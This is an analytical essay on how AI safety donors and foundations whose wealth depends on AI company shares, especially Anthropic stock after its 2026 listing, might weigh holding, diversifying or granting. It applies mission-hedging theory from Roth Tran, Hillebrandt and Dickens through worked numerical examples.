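# Hold, Diversify or Spend: How AI Safety Funders Can Manage Wealth Tied to AI Companies

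## The choice facing safety funders whose money is in AI shares

AI safety is research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies do some of this work, and nonprofits and universities do much of the rest, largely on donated money. A growing part of that money depends on the share prices of AI companies. A donor or foundation whose money depends on those prices is an *AI-exposed funder*. Its budget rises and falls with the AI industry, whatever happens to the risks it wants to reduce.

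A funder can keep the AI shares it plans to spend on safety, swap them for other assets and make grants later, or sell them and grant the money now. Most plans will combine these options, so the funder has to decide how much to put into each and when. Keeping the shares makes sense because they should be worth most if AI advances fast, which may be when safety work most needs money. But a single company's stock can lose half its value for reasons unrelated to safety. Research also takes years, so a grant made after dangerous systems arrive may do very little good.

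The value of a funder's AI shares can change quickly. A foundation with one million shares of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a stake worth as little as $74 million in the week of November 23, 2026, and about $120 million on December 3.

### Who holds the money

Most of the publicly available figures concern Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and the stock began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The underwriting banks used an option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion when the sale closed (Anthropic, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that would be created by employees' options and similar rights.

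Anthropic's seven founders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, and each has pledged 80% of their stake to philanthropy. At the offer price, the pledged shares are worth $112 billion. The pledges are not binding. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's listing documents describe them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the timing, amounts and recipients remain open. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders could give through ordinary charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that pay out grants later.

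Voting power, which often leads founders of other companies to keep their stock, is a weak reason for Anthropic's founders to keep theirs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company the founders jointly own. According to Sataua, a founder who keeps just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing stays a member of that company, so they could give away the other 98% and still help decide how the special share's votes are cast.

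The next group is Anthropic's staff, about half of whom take part in a program in which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds matching shares. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, both at $95 a share. Anthropic has not published a total.

Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its fully diluted total at the end of June, to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns outright. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explains that it chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. Its board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch put the baseline at the $83 offer price, which would set the first trigger near $124.50. The stock reached $123.18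 on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The fund may therefore end up with more Anthropic stock after a large rise, when an investor who wanted to limit risk would sell some.

Some older safety donors are exposed too. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Their grantmaking organization, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from it. Facebook's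 parent company, Meta, is a large AI developer, so the value of any of the fortune still in Meta stock also depends on how the industry does.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing AI safety donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, though later share issues may have reduced that stake. OpenAI has no public share price yet, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that its latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, each percentage point of the company is worth $12.5 billion.

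### What a change in the share price does

The fund's shares, the staff pledges with their match, and the founders' pledge add up to about 3 billion Anthropic shares. The staff portion is an inference from $76 billion at $95 a share, which gives 800 million shares. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes intended giving by about $3 billion. The table shows intended giving, in billions of dollars, at four prices from the stock's first two weeks.

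| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Staff pledges and match | Founders' 80% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, week of November 23) | 63 | 59 | 100 | 221 |
| $83 (offer price) | 70 | 66 | 112 | 249 |
| $95 (early trading, November 19) | 80 | 76 | 128 | 285 |
| About $120 (December 3) | 102 | 96 | 162 | 360 |

Some totals are off by one because of rounding. The low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The top and bottom rows differ by about $139 billion and are less than two weeks apart, with every pledge held fixed. That difference is about 17 times the total Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The founders' pledge had already grown before the listing. In late October, Sataua valued it at $79 billion, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, and by December 3 it was worth about twice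 as much.

Press reports of the company's total value can be confusing. On December 3, with the stock at $118.86, the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported a market value of $1.57 trillion (*Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, 2026), which looks like almost no gain on the $1.5 trillion listing valuation. But that figure implies about 13 billion shares, while the listing valuation implies about 18 billion. At 18 billion shares, a price of $120 makes the company worth roughly $2.2 trillion.

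None of these totals is cash. Selling all three billion shares at once would push the price down, because that is more than two and a half times the number investors bought in the offering. Most holders cannot yet sell all their shares, because sale restrictions run into 2027.

### How much of it is for AI safety

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will pay for AI safety work. The one example Anthropic has worked through for the fund is AI's effect on workers. The company says it keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. This suggests that the fund's money is mainly for other things, though the terms don't rule out safety grants.

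The staff are harder to predict. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good per dollar. AI safety is one of its main causes, but so are malaria prevention and animal welfare. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that nonprofits that test AI models, study alignment or design governance rules will do well out of this money, and that groups campaigning to pause AI will get little. Some of the organizations best placed to check on AI companies will refuse it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

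Some of the money may never arrive. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend toward "modest giving or inaction" in the early years, though he expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually.

AI safety would receive about $7 billion if 2% of the $360 billion went to it, and $72 billion if 20% did. Both percentages are guesses, and the gap between them is much larger than any change in the share price in its first two weeks. For the field as a whole, then, the donors' choice of cause probably matters more than how they invest. A funder who has already set shares aside for safety has made that choice and mainly has to decide how to invest them.

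### Ideas from economics and finance

The *marginal value of money* is the good that one more dollar of grants would do in a given future. Another $1 million does a lot of good if a strong research team would close next month without it, but little if every strong team already has its budget. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, applied this to Anthropic's listing in December 2025. He reasoned that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own dollars do more good before it arrives.

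Kaufman's reasoning relies on *diminishing returns*. A sensible funder pays for the best projects first, so each extra dollar does less good as spending rises. A common simplification is that the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. On that assumption, a dollar added to a $100 million budget does a tenth as much good as a dollar added to a $10 million budget.

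*Volatility* is the standard deviation of yearly returns, a measure of how far they typically stray from their average. An asset that gains 50% one year and loses 30% the next has an average return of 10% and a volatility of 40%. Large swings reduce growth even when the average return stays the same. This asset turns $100 into $105 over the two years, while a steady 10% a year would turn it into $121.

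When each extra dollar does less good than the last, volatile shares are worth less to a funder than their average value. Suppose the shares will be worth either $50 million or $150 million, with equal chances, and the good done grows with the logarithm of the money spent. The shares average $100 million but do only as much expected good as a certain sum of about $87 million (the square root of 50 times 150), so the funder should accept any safe offer above that. This is the basic argument against keeping a fortune in one stock. It depends, however, on a given budget doing the same good whether the stock has soared or crashed. If money does much more good in futures where AI stocks soar, keeping the shares can be the better choice.

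*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, from +1 (always in step) through 0 (no linear relationship) to −1 (always opposite). AI shares are less closely linked than the label suggests. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6% after Jensen Huang was reinstated as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic's stock fell by 1.4%. In early trading on December 3, Anthropic was up 6.3% and Nvidia was down 3.5%. Two days are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they give funders a reason not to treat "AI shares" as one asset.

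*Diversification* means spreading wealth over assets that do not all fall together. For two assets with the same volatility σ and correlation ρ, a portfolio split equally between them has volatility

$$\sigma_p = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two stocks each have a volatility of 60% and are uncorrelated, an equal mix of them has a volatility of 42%. If their correlation is 0.8, the mix has a volatility of 57%. A funder who sells half its Anthropic shares to buy shares in another AI company may therefore pay for the trade without reducing its risk much.

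The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed the safety field the risk of depending on one company. Nonprofits that had counted on grants from FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, lost them. Some recipients also had to return money because FTX was a fraud. Kaufman argues that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic stock would not face that problem, even if the whole industry crashed. Grants that donors had promised but not yet paid would still be at risk.

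*Leverage* means investing borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. If a funder invests $100 million of its own and $100 million it has borrowed, it gains 60% on its own money, before interest, when the investment rises by 30%, and loses all of its own money when the investment falls by 50%. Few holders of Anthropic stock need a bigger bet on AI, but a funder with little AI stock could use leverage to get one.

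### The questions in order

Once a funder has decided how many of its shares are for safety work, it has six questions to answer in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. In which futures does an extra dollar for safety do the most good? If it does the same good whether AI advances quickly or slowly, the funder should judge AI shares as any other investor would, by return and risk.
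2. Do AI shares actually rise in those futures, and by enough to make up for their volatility? Fast progress could enrich a rival or the chipmakers, or end in a government takeover that leaves shareholders with little.
3. What fraction of the funder's wealth should stay in AI shares? A good reason to keep some of them is not yet a reason to keep them all.
4. What share of its capital should the funder grant each year? The answer depends on how long the funder thinks it has before advanced AI arrives, and on how much money other donors will bring in the meantime.
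5. Do high share prices justify making grants earlier than that schedule? They do if the funder expects prices to fall, or expects good projects to go without money in the next year or two.
6. How can the funder carry the plan out, given the limits on when it may sell, the tax on a sale and the rules of whatever charitable vehicle holds the shares?

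## Why a funder might hold shares that rise when its cause gets worse

A foundation that fights lung cancer needs money most when smoking is rising, which is probably also when tobacco shares do well. If it owns tobacco shares, its budget grows along with the problem. If smoking dies out, the shares collapse, but then the foundation has much less to do. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017) named this strategy *mission hedging* in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* and built the first formal model of it. A mission hedger holds assets that gain value in futures where its cause gets worse and money for it does more good.

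A funder's *mission target* is the quantity it hedges against. For the lung cancer foundation this is the amount of smoking, and for an AI safety funder it is the pace of AI progress. A *hedge asset* is an investment the funder buys because its value moves with the mission target. In *Mission insurance* (2019), an interview for the American Economic Association, Roth Tran compared the strategy to an insurance policy. When a tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, its share price rises, and a foundation that owns the stock can spend the gain on fighting back.

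### The model and its central result

In Roth Tran's model, a foundation starts with an endowment a₀ and wants to reduce a harmful activity whose level is b₀. It has to invest before it knows how bad the activity will get.

1. The foundation divides its endowment among assets, putting a share αᵢ into each asset i.
2. A shock moves the activity from b₀ to b₁. The same shock determines the assets' returns, so the endowment becomes a₁ = a₀(1 + rₚ), where rₚ is the return on the whole portfolio.
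3. The foundation spends all of a₁ on an intervention, which brings the activity to a final level b₂ = y(a₁, b₁).
4. The foundation's utility, U(b₂), falls as the remaining activity rises.

The foundation chooses the shares αᵢ that give the highest expected utility. It values money only for the harm that money prevents. The foundation spends everything at once, so the model doesn't address how fast to give. In the basic version, the foundation's purchases don't affect the harmful activity.

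Suppose the foundation moves a small share of its portfolio from asset k to asset j. For each unit of that share, its final endowment changes by a₀(r_j − r_k), the starting endowment times the difference in returns. To turn that money into utility, multiply it by U_A, the *marginal utility of assets*. This is Roth Tran's version of the marginal value of money: the extra utility from one more dollar after the shock. Averaging over all futures gives

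$$\frac{dEU}{d\alpha_j} = a_0\,E\left[U_A\,(r_j - r_k)\right]$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the *covariance*, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. The expression therefore splits in two:

$$\frac{dEU}{d\alpha_j} = a_0\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\; r_j - r_k) + a_0\,E[U_A]\,E[r_j - r_k]$$

The first term, the covariance, is the reason to hedge, and it is positive when asset j does better than asset k in the futures where a dollar does the most good. The second term is the difference in expected returns, which an ordinary investor also cares about, multiplied by the average value of a dollar. A large enough covariance can justify moving money into an asset with a lower expected return.

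### When a growing problem makes money more useful

The covariance helps the foundation only if an extra dollar does more good when there is more of the harmful activity. In Roth Tran's notation, this condition is U_AB > 0, where U_AB is the change in U_A as b₁ rises. Differentiating the utility function shows two ways to meet it:

$$U_{AB} = U''(b_2)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_1}\frac{\partial y}{\partial b_1} + U'(b_2)\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial a_1\,\partial b_1}$$

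The first term is positive if each additional unit of the activity does more damage than the one before. Roth Tran's example is habitat loss. Losing the first part of a species' habitat does little harm, while losing the last part can be a disaster. (Her working paper prints U″ as positive or zero, which contradicts her own description of growing damage and looks like a slip. The derivation above doesn't depend on it.)

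The second term is positive if the intervention's effect grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Suppose a $10 million advertising campaign persuades 5% of smokers to quit. The same $10 million would persuade one million people to quit in a country with 20 million smokers and two million in a country with 40 million.

Neither condition holds if a program spends a fixed amount per person who quits and every smoker does the same harm. A dollar then does the same good however many people smoke, so the foundation has no reason to hedge. If a dollar does less good as the problem grows, the covariance changes sign and the funder should consider *mission leveraging*, or holding assets that gain value when the cause is going well. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* treats hedging as one version of *mission-correlated investing*, the wider practice of seeking returns that are high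 when grants do the most good.

### An example with two futures

A hypothetical funder has $100 million and faces two equally likely futures. If AI advances fast, each dollar spent on safety does 2 units of good, and if it advances slowly, each dollar does 1 unit. A hedge asset multiplies the funder's money by 1.6 if AI advances fast and by 0.6 if it advances slowly. A diversified portfolio multiplies it by 1.1 either way.

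| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from the hedge asset ($m) | 160 | 60 | 110 |
| Money from the diversified portfolio ($m) | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Good done with the hedge asset | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Good done with the diversified portfolio | 220 | 110 | 165 |

Both investments produce $110 million on average, but the hedge asset does 190 million units of good and the diversified portfolio does 165 million. The difference of 25 million is the covariance term. In the fast future, a dollar does 0.5 units more good than its average of 1.5, and the hedge asset's return is 0.5 higher than the diversified portfolio's. In the slow future, both are 0.5 lower. The covariance is therefore 0.25, which multiplied by $100 million gives 25 million units.

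On these numbers the funder should put everything into the hedge asset, because a dollar does the same good whether it is the first or the hundred-millionth. That is rarely realistic. Suppose instead that the good done grows with the logarithm of spending and still counts double in the fast future. If the funder puts a share x into the hedge asset, it maximizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\ln(1.1 + 0.5x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.1 - 0.5x)$$

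The best share is x = 1.1/1.5, or about 73%. The funder ends up with about $147 million if AI is fast and $73 million if it is slow, so it has twice as much money in the future where money counts double. At this share, the last dollar does the same amount of good in both futures, so the covariance is zero and the funder gains nothing by moving money either way.

Many AI-exposed funders start with nearly everything in the hedge asset. In this example, such a funder would have $160 million in the fast future and $60 million in the slow one. It would have so little in the slow future that an extra dollar would do more good there, even though spending counts only half as much. The funder should therefore sell about 27% of its holding.

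Choosing the right position brings a modest benefit. Compared with full diversification, holding 73% does as much good as having 5.8% more money in both futures, and holding 100% does as much good as having 4.9% more. If the funder is mistaken and a given budget does the same good in both futures, the 73% position is as bad as losing 5.7% of its money, and the 100% position is as bad as losing 11%. Holding 100% instead of 73% therefore gives up little if the funder is right about the two futures, but nearly doubles the loss if it is wrong.

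The best share is also sensitive to the assumed ratio. If money counts 1.5 times as much in the fast future, the funder should hold 44% in the hedge asset. It should hold 100% only if the ratio is about 2.7 or more.

### Hedging and expecting a share to beat the market

A funder can hold AI shares as a hedge even if it believes the market has priced them correctly. In the example, the hedge asset's expected return is no better than the diversified portfolio's. A funder who thinks the market underestimates AI has a separate reason to own the shares, which would also apply to a purely selfish investor with the same opinion.

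The two reasons correspond to the two terms in Roth Tran's result. Suppose the funder expects the hedge asset to multiply its money by 1.7 or 0.7, ten percentage points better in each future. In the simple version, where each dollar does 2 units of good or 1, the good done rises from 190 units to 205. That is 40 units more than diversification achieves, with 25 coming from hedging and 15 from the forecast. If the funder is wrong that the shares are underpriced, it gets only the 25 units from hedging.

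Hedging can even be worth a financial loss. In the simple version, the hedge asset's return could be 16.7 percentage points lower in both futures before the funder would do better to diversify. It would then lose 6.7% on average, while the diversified portfolio gained 10%. *When to diversify?*, a post published after FTX collapsed, treats this allowance as a "mission-correlated return" that investors can add to the financial one:

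$$\text{mission-correlated return} = \rho \times \sigma_{\text{return}} \times \sigma_{\text{impact}}$$

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the asset's return and the good a dollar does, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of the return and of the good per dollar relative to its average. The example uses a correlation of 1 and standard deviations of 50% for returns and 33.3% for relative impact, which gives 16.7%. But a correlation of 1 is very generous, since the post's own example of a donor focused on AI risk assumes 0.3. That would cut the allowance to 5% if the other numbers stayed the same.

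It is less clear whether hedgers have to accept lower returns. Baker, Hollifield and Osambela (2022), in *Asset Prices and Portfolios with Externalities*, conclude from elementary portfolio theory that environmentalists should hold more shares of polluting firms than other investors do. In the 2019 version of the paper, demand for the hedge also raises polluting firms' valuations. Investors then pay more for the same future profits and earn a lower return, which is much like paying an insurance premium.

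In most of the studies Roth Tran reviews, tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares have earned more than comparable ones, possibly because many institutions refuse to own them. Institutions don't seem to shun AI shares in the same way, so a safety funder probably shouldn't count on similar extra returns.

### Which part of a share's risk helps

Roth Tran separates the risks of a share with the *Capital Asset Pricing Model*, a standard theory of how returns relate to the market as a whole. The return on share i is

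$$r_i = r_f + \beta_i\,(r_m - r_f) + \varepsilon_i$$

where r_f is the return on a safe asset, r_m is the market's return, β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and ε is the part specific to the firm. Putting this into the central result, with the starting endowment set to 1, gives three terms:

$$\frac{dEU}{d\alpha_j} = \underbrace{E[U_A]\,E[r_j - r_k]}_{\text{expected return}} + \underbrace{(\beta_j - \beta_k)\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\, r_m - r_f)}_{\text{market risk}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\, \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k)}_{\text{firm-specific risk}}$$

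Market risk can help or hurt a funder, depending on the cause it supports. A foundation that trains unemployed people needs more money in a recession, so it might prefer shares with a low β. One that protects open land from builders might want a high β if construction speeds up when markets boom.

Mission hedging depends on firm-specific risk, which investors normally diversify away because in this theory it earns them nothing. But smoking rates can change a tobacco company's profits without much effect on the wider economy, and a lung cancer foundation may want that exposure.

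But a lot of firm-specific risk has nothing to do with the mission. Suppose an AI company loses its biggest customers to a rival, and its shares fall by 20% while the market stays flat. The whole fall is firm-specific, but AI is advancing as fast as before and safety grants are just as useful. A funder with only that company's shares takes the loss and gets no hedging benefit.

### Divesting, ignoring the mission, or hedging

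Most foundations do one of two other things. Some divest, selling or refusing to buy shares in firms they object to. Others keep what Roth Tran calls a "firewall" between investing and grantmaking: their managers seek the best financial return for the risk, and their program staff spend the proceeds. To explain these choices, she gives each asset a score e for how objectionable the foundation finds it. The portfolio's average score is eₚ, and three more terms join the formula:

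$$(e_j - e_k)\left\{E[U_A\,D'(e_p)] + E[U_B\,B_e(e_p)] + E[U_e]\right\}$$

D′ is the change in donations as the portfolio becomes more objectionable. Bₑ is the extra harmful activity that the investment causes, and U_B is the utility lost per unit of it. Uₑ is distaste, the discomfort of owning the shares at all. Each term counts against the more objectionable asset or equals zero.

| What the funder considers | Divestment | Firewall | Mission hedging |
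|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm-specific risk tied to the mission | No | No | Yes |
| Lost donations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effects on the firm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distaste | Yes | No | Yes |

A foundation that weighs all six may still decide to divest, for example if its donors would otherwise leave. But if the last three are small, then by Roth Tran's result, firewall foundations own too little of the firms they oppose, and divesting foundations own even less.

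Roth Tran found that 64% of US private foundations received no donations in 2011, so losing donations would matter only to a minority. She also thought it hard to imagine grantees turning down the Gates Foundation's money because of its investments. Grantees in AI safety may be more willing to refuse, since METR already turns down money from AI companies and their executives.

Roth Tran's evidence on how investors affect firms is mixed. One model she cites, by Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, implies that environmentalists would need to control at least 20% of all investment before their refusal to own a polluting firm made it clean up. More recently, Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that firms cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of them, apparently without pressure from shareholder votes. If so, owning the shares could reduce the harm. Neither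 result transfers easily to AI philanthropy, where a few donors hold billions of dollars of one company's stock. The foundations in the fossil-fuel divestment campaign she examined averaged about $116 million each.

Distaste for owning such shares is harder to argue with. The interview gives the example of an anti-smoking group whose founder lost both parents to lung cancer and can't bear to own Philip Morris shares.

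The strength of the hedge also depends on what the grants do. If investors expect an anti-smoking foundation to spend its gains on campaigns that cut tobacco profits, they will bid tobacco shares up by less when smoking rises, which weakens the hedge. Research on capturing carbon does not cut oil companies' profits in this way. By the same logic, AI shares should be a better hedge for a funder of technical safety research, which AI companies can use, than for one that campaigns to stop those companies. Roth Tran also warns that staff whose salaries depend on the shares might fight the company less hard.

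Roth Tran became more cautious about this conclusion over time. In the first draft, Roth Tran (2015) wrote that endowments with such missions "should skew investment" toward the firms they oppose, unless expected returns were too low. By 2017 she wrote that they "may benefit" from doing so, and the version in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Roth Tran 2019) keeps the weaker wording. She found little agreement on how large the terms are and recommends judging each case separately. Hedging probably also does less for a foundation with several missions. She told an interviewer that it is "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and that universities, whose missions have little to do with climate change, could still be right to sell their oil shares.

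### From tobacco to AI

Hauke Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, applied the idea to many more causes. Animal welfare donors could own meat companies and spend the profits on lab-grown meat. The International Monetary Fund, which has a mandate to promote employment, could own the technology companies that might put people out of work. Donors worried about AI could buy shares in companies that might speed up dangerous systems, then give the profits to organizations that guard against them. He also extended the idea to careers, suggesting that someone could join a harmful company to be in a position to blow the whistle.

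In his climate change example, a $1 million endowment in fossil-fuel shares earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while a diversified one earns $50,000 either way. Each $1,000 of grants buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the fossil-fuel shares pay for an average of 3,050 years of healthy life and the diversified portfolio for 2,750, even though the shares earn $15,000 less on average.

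That is an 11% improvement, but it counts only one year's profits. If the foundation spent the whole endowment, as Roth Tran's does, the totals would be 58,050 and 57,750 healthy years. The gain would still be 300, or about 0.5%. Hedging does little when returns differ by only a few percent between futures, however much the value of money changes. Returns on AI shares could plausibly differ by far more.

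Hillebrandt also recommends owning companies that cause the harm, rather than ones whose shares only move with it. He imagines the World Health Organization buying shares in medical device makers and finding that device sales and global health were both poor in the same year. But Roth Tran's result requires only that the shares' returns covary with the harm, and she suggests a tobacco-related medical device company as a substitute for tobacco shares. Causation is best seen as a reason to expect the covariance to last.

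In a 2021 comment on Hillebrandt's post, Jonas Vollmer roughly estimated the value of such a hedge for AI. He assumed that AI shares would return 20% a year for ten years if advanced AI was coming soon, and less than the global market if it wasn't. He also assumed that money would be ten times as useful in the first case, and that the good done would grow with the logarithm of spending. He kept the shares' overall expected return at or below the market's, because "otherwise we're just making a bet on AI". Under these assumptions, hedging was worth about as much as an extra 2% return a year. Vollmer guessed that a funder who thought the market was underpricing an early arrival of advanced AI would gain more from betting on it than from hedging.

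Michael Dickens replied that the estimate left out volatility. If AI shares are twice as volatile as the market, they compound more slowly, and he calculated that this turns the 2% gain into a 1.1% loss. He was only about 60% confident in the calculation, which was for a portfolio made up entirely of AI shares, so a smaller holding could still help.

Hillebrandt thought hedging might suit AI risk, especially if AI improves gradually, but he also saw how it could fail. Grants may do more good as share prices rise for a while, then less as prices keep rising, because it has become too late to change the outcome. A funder still holding its AI shares at that point would have its largest budget ever but very little worth funding.

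## Judging in which futures safety money is worth most

Hillebrandt worries that a funder might be richest when little is left worth funding. This can happen because AI progress doesn't necessarily make grants more valuable. The good a safety dollar does in a given future depends on how great the danger is, how much grants can still reduce it, and whether the money arrives early enough to be used. These factors multiply, so if any one is zero, the dollar does nothing for safety.

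Jonathan Harris argues more generally in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* that it isn't enough for returns to rise as the world gets worse, because money can't help in some terrible futures.

### Hedging and leveraging

The state of the world does affect how widely outcomes vary. Harris adds the good a funder does to the "background" good that would exist without the funder. Mission hedging makes this total vary less between good and bad futures, and mission leveraging makes it vary more.

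Suppose the background is 500 million units of good if things go well and 200 million if they go badly, and that the two are equally likely. As in the earlier two-future example, a funder can have $110 million in both futures, or $160 million in the future where each dollar does 2 units of good and $60 million in the one where each dollar does 1.

| Total good, in millions of units | Things go well | Things go badly | Average | Gap |
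|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars do more in the bad future: diversified | 610 | 420 | 515 | 190 |
| Dollars do more in the bad future: hedging | 560 | 520 | 540 | 40 |
| Dollars do more in the good future: diversified | 720 | 310 | 515 | 410 |
| Dollars do more in the good future: leveraging | 820 | 260 | 540 | 560 |

Both strategies add 25 million units on average. Hedging also makes the bad future much better, which is why Harris calls it a "win-win". Leveraging makes the bad future worse, so it suits only a funder who cares more about the average than about the worst case.

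Holding AI shares is hedging if high share prices mean that AI companies are racing ahead of safety research. It is leveraging if high prices mean that AI is going smoothly and the funder thinks its best grants are ones that shape a rich and safe future. An institute that trains researchers over twenty years probably does most of its good if AI comes slowly, so it should own fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor.

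### How AI progress changes the value of research

Michael Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, tried several ways of connecting AI progress to the value of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The simplest is linear: the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to progress. If b is the amount of progress and u′(W) is the value of an extra dollar to a funder with wealth W when b is 1, then

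$$\text{marginal value of money} = b \times u'(W)$$

and 10% more progress makes each dollar 10% more useful. This favors hedging, but only mildly. Dickens compares it with a bakery that has a 10% profit margin and no cost except wheat. A 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out about half its profit, so the bakery badly wants insurance. A funder that sees 5% more AI progress finds its dollars only 5% more useful.

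Dickens thought the linear shape made sense for carbon emissions but was doubtful about AI, which might either go extremely well or kill everyone. His all-or-nothing version works like this:

1. Transformative AI arrives after an unknown amount of progress.
2. If the field has done enough alignment research by then, the outcome is worth 1. If it hasn't, the outcome is worth 0.
3. Nobody knows how much research is enough, but the funder can put a probability on each amount.

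A grant now matters only if it takes the field from too little research to enough for success. If the field completes S units of research in time, one more unit raises the chance of success by f(S), the probability density at S of the amount required for success. Faster AI progress leaves less time for research, which lowers S and can raise or lower f(S).

Suppose the amount of research required follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30. If the field would complete 130 units at the normal pace of AI progress and 100 at a faster one, the speed-up makes a unit of research 65% more valuable, and AI shares are a hedge. But if the field would complete 100 units at the normal pace and 70 at the faster one, the speed-up makes a unit 39% less valuable. The funder should then want more money in the slower future, and so fewer AI shares.

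So a funder who thinks alignment is nearly on track and one who thinks it is far behind should take opposite positions, even if they agree on everything else. Dickens noticed that this version might recommend leveraging but set it aside because the answer depends so heavily on the probabilities chosen. The exception is when the funder has no idea of even the order of magnitude of research required. Every doubling is then equally likely to include the right amount, so f(S) is proportional to 1/S, and less research always makes the next unit more valuable.

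Dickens himself preferred to think of research as drawing ideas from an urn, most promising first, where any idea might be the one that solves alignment. If AI is decades away, paying for a draw now adds little because somebody else would probably have drawn the same idea later, but if AI is close, there may be no later draw. He assumes that a draw's added value is inversely proportional to the time left, so halving the time doubles the value, which brings him back to the linear shape.

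One weakness of the urn model is that drawing from the urn takes no time. In practice, a doctoral student who needs three years to finish a project contributes nothing if AI arrives in two. Dickens admitted that he had no strong justification for any of these shapes, and put a 75% chance on the linear one overstating the value of hedging. His estimate seems reasonable, since long projects lose value as the deadline gets closer and the linear shape leaves this out.

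### Testing the futures one by one

The table gives rough judgments about six futures. The hedge works if money does the most good in the futures where AI shares rise.

| Future | Danger | Can grants help? | Time to use the money | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, gradual progress | High | Yes | A few years | Up |
| A sudden leap | Very high | Perhaps | Months or less | Up, perhaps too late |
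| A serious AI accident | High | Yes, especially on policy | Longer, if labs slow down | Down |
| Strict regulation that works | Lower | Yes | Longer | Down |
| A less careful rival wins | Higher | Less than before | Short | Down for the losers |
| AI disappoints | Low for now | Yes, with little urgency | Perhaps decades | Down |

Mission hedgers have fast, gradual progress in mind, and the main doubt about this future is whether funders would have enough time to use their gains. Very high returns on AI companies are evidence of short *AI timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people at most work. A funder whose shares have risen tenfold probably also has less time than it thought.

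Suppose a grant takes L years to produce useful research, and AI too powerful for further research to help arrives T years after the shares rise. If the funder spends evenly over those T years, everything it spends in the last L years is wasted, so the useful fraction is 1 − L/T. If the shares multiplied its money by m, waiting beats having granted the original sum in time only if

$$m\left(1-\frac{L}{T}\right) > 1 \quad\text{or}\quad T > \frac{mL}{m-1}$$

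With a two-year delay and shares that triple, the funder needs at least three years. If the shares rise tenfold, it still needs about two years and three months. Both figures are too favorable to waiting, because ten times the money rarely does ten times as much good. The delay matters more than the size of the gain, so hedging suits a funder that can buy computing time for an existing research team better than it suits one that trains new researchers.

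Dickens similarly concluded that a hedger could spend the gains only if share prices took off "well before AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level), which requires a gradual transition. He also tried a version in which a funder's wealth compounds until AI arrives, and found no reasonable inputs that favored hedging.

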